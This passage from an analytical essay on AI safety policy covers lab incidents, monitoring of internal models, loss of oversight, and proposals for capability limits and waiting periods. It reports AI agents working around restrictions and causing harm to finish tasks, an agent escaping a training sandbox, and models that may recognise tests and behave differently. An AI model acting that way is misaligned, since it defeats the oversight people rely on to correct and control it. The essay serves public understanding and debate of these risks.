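The incidents look more like what Hubinger feared, since capable agents caused harm in their determination to finish a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But these agents weren't patiently seeking power. Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 at work inside the company and found that the model worked around its restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Every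 workaround was aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term deception. This evidence is useful because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test, but it covers only the misbehaviour that the monitors caught.

Stronger models can also become more dangerous while behaving better. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described it as the company's best-aligned model on nearly every measure, but probably its greatest alignment risk so far. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the last one but can do ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great. Leike could therefore be right about the trend in behaviour even if people become less safe.

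Both readings depend on people continuing to see what AIs are doing. For *Loss of Oversight*, a study for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than 20 ways in which this could get harder. Much current monitoring relies on models reasoning in readable text, which they may stop doing as companies change how they train and build them. Methods that read a model's internal activity could replace some of the lost oversight, but according to the study they aren't mature enough yet. Taylor personally thinks that oversight today is fairly decent, "Not great, not terrible", and that it may still be easier now than it will be later.

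A better test of the two readings would be whether a model still behaves well when it has no reason to suspect it is being evaluated. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this question, and nobody has published an answer for Mythos 5.2.

### Why the same finding can support either plan

Incidents are an argument for delay because they show that developers don't fully control their AIs, but they also show researchers what to fix. Anthropic changed its practices within a month of disclosing its incidents, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Amodei cites the incident involving Hugging Face as a reason to slow down, but he also calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

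He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and that trying to make AI safe by studying them would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for saving a limited delay for the sweet spot.

Good behaviour by AIs could lead a lab towards handoff in two ways. First, it makes scheming look less likely. Second, it may make governments less willing to pay for monitoring equipment or negotiate with rivals, which would leave the lab with fewer ways to get more time if it later needs it. In the model of a rushed handoff, having fewer ways to get time raises the risk of keeping control, so handing off looks better by comparison even if the AIs are no more trustworthy.

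Misbehaviour makes the AIs look less trustworthy, and it may frighten governments into making delay possible. But if developers only teach the AI to hide the warning signs, governments may relax anyway. Fixing the cause of a failure takes longer than hiding the failure, so a lab in a hurry is more likely to hide it by accident.

### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

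The report doesn't show how common these views are, and unhappy employees may be more willing to talk to journalists. But those who did talk have seen models that outsiders haven't. If they are right, the results for Mythos 5.2 understate the problem, because a lab would consider its strongest AIs for a handoff.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but a handoff takes place inside the company, where an unreleased model can still do AI research, train its successor or weaken the company's monitoring. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

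The employees who want training to stop seem to assume that a fix will take longer to develop than the next model, or that nobody can trust a rushed fix. Those who think the problem is fixable need a way to tell whether their fix worked, which is difficult when models can recognise tests.

### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

Six days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is a form of Carlsmith's greenlighting in which the companies set the standard.

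In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This objection to full handoff applies even if the AI isn't scheming. Greenblatt and Stastny would let trustworthy AIs make decisions that people can't check, but under OpenAI's principle, trustworthiness wouldn't be enough.

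Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't give a number for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If Taylor and colleagues are right about how monitoring may weaken, companies could reach that limit because they could no longer follow their AIs' reasoning, even if the AIs had become only slightly more capable.

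OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. OpenAI's pretraining loss was about 0.99 with GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Because pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, this is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

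A small difference in loss therefore matters a great deal, and companies might have little time to agree on a limit. If they set the limit 0.05 below OpenAI's current loss, OpenAI would reach it in about four months at the pace since February 2026, compared with more than two years at the earlier pace.

Better algorithms would undermine the limits on computing power in MIRI's treaty. A limit based on loss would be less vulnerable to this, because algorithms that improve pretraining also lower the loss. For roughly this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers loss a much better basis for a limit than computing power alone, though he isn't sure it is the right basis.

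OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is some evidence that OpenAI is willing to slow down. Altman and Brockman want common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Their plan depends on trust between rivals, and each company would measure itself.

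In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 7 December, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put the aim more strongly: "We must establish a stopping point." Neither he nor OpenAI has said where that point would be.

### Kaplan's reply on measurement

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But each company tests its models on private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic. Companies could test on a shared sample instead, but they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data, because models predict text better when they have been trained on it.

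Kaplan also worries that a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. He thinks this "may be a more dangerous path". One possible reason is that reinforcement learning on long tasks is the kind of training Hubinger expects to produce AIs that seek power. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore push companies towards the danger Hubinger fears most.

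In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. Among freely downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities have grown 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The illustrative 20-month window for using AI on safety work would then grow to about 38 months, with the confidence interval giving a range of 27 to 57 months. Companies with no other way to improve their models might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would shorten the window again.

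Kaplan's stated aim is narrower than OpenAI's. He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, because nobody is certain enough about alignment. A measure that misses half of AI progress is a poor guide to when such self-improvement will happen. His post also raises the idea of having outside evaluators work inside the companies, so that each company has less need to trust its rivals' figures. In September Anthropic promised to give such evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and it has since begun working with them. The evaluators could also see the unreleased models that worry the staff. But the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show that people inside a company may learn things they can't tell outsiders.

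### Anthropic's waiting period

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. Under the law, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. This would give the company time to study the model before depending on it for research. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

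Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate what these steps would achieve:

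| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that postponement. All the estimates are medians of very wide ranges. He considers the 14-day wait worthwhile partly as practice.

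In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. By Lifland's estimate, even the 90-day rule would provide less than half a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Amodei does present the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, so a fairer criticism is that the larger steps would also provide less time than he says he wants.

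Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping on safety research. They therefore need cooperation from different parties. A delay of a year or two might fit within the American lead, or nearly so, if the leading companies and their own government cooperate. A delay of many years would outlast the lead, so it would also need China's cooperation. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as competition with China allowed.

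Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But a company might not discover this in time if its models recognise most of its tests.
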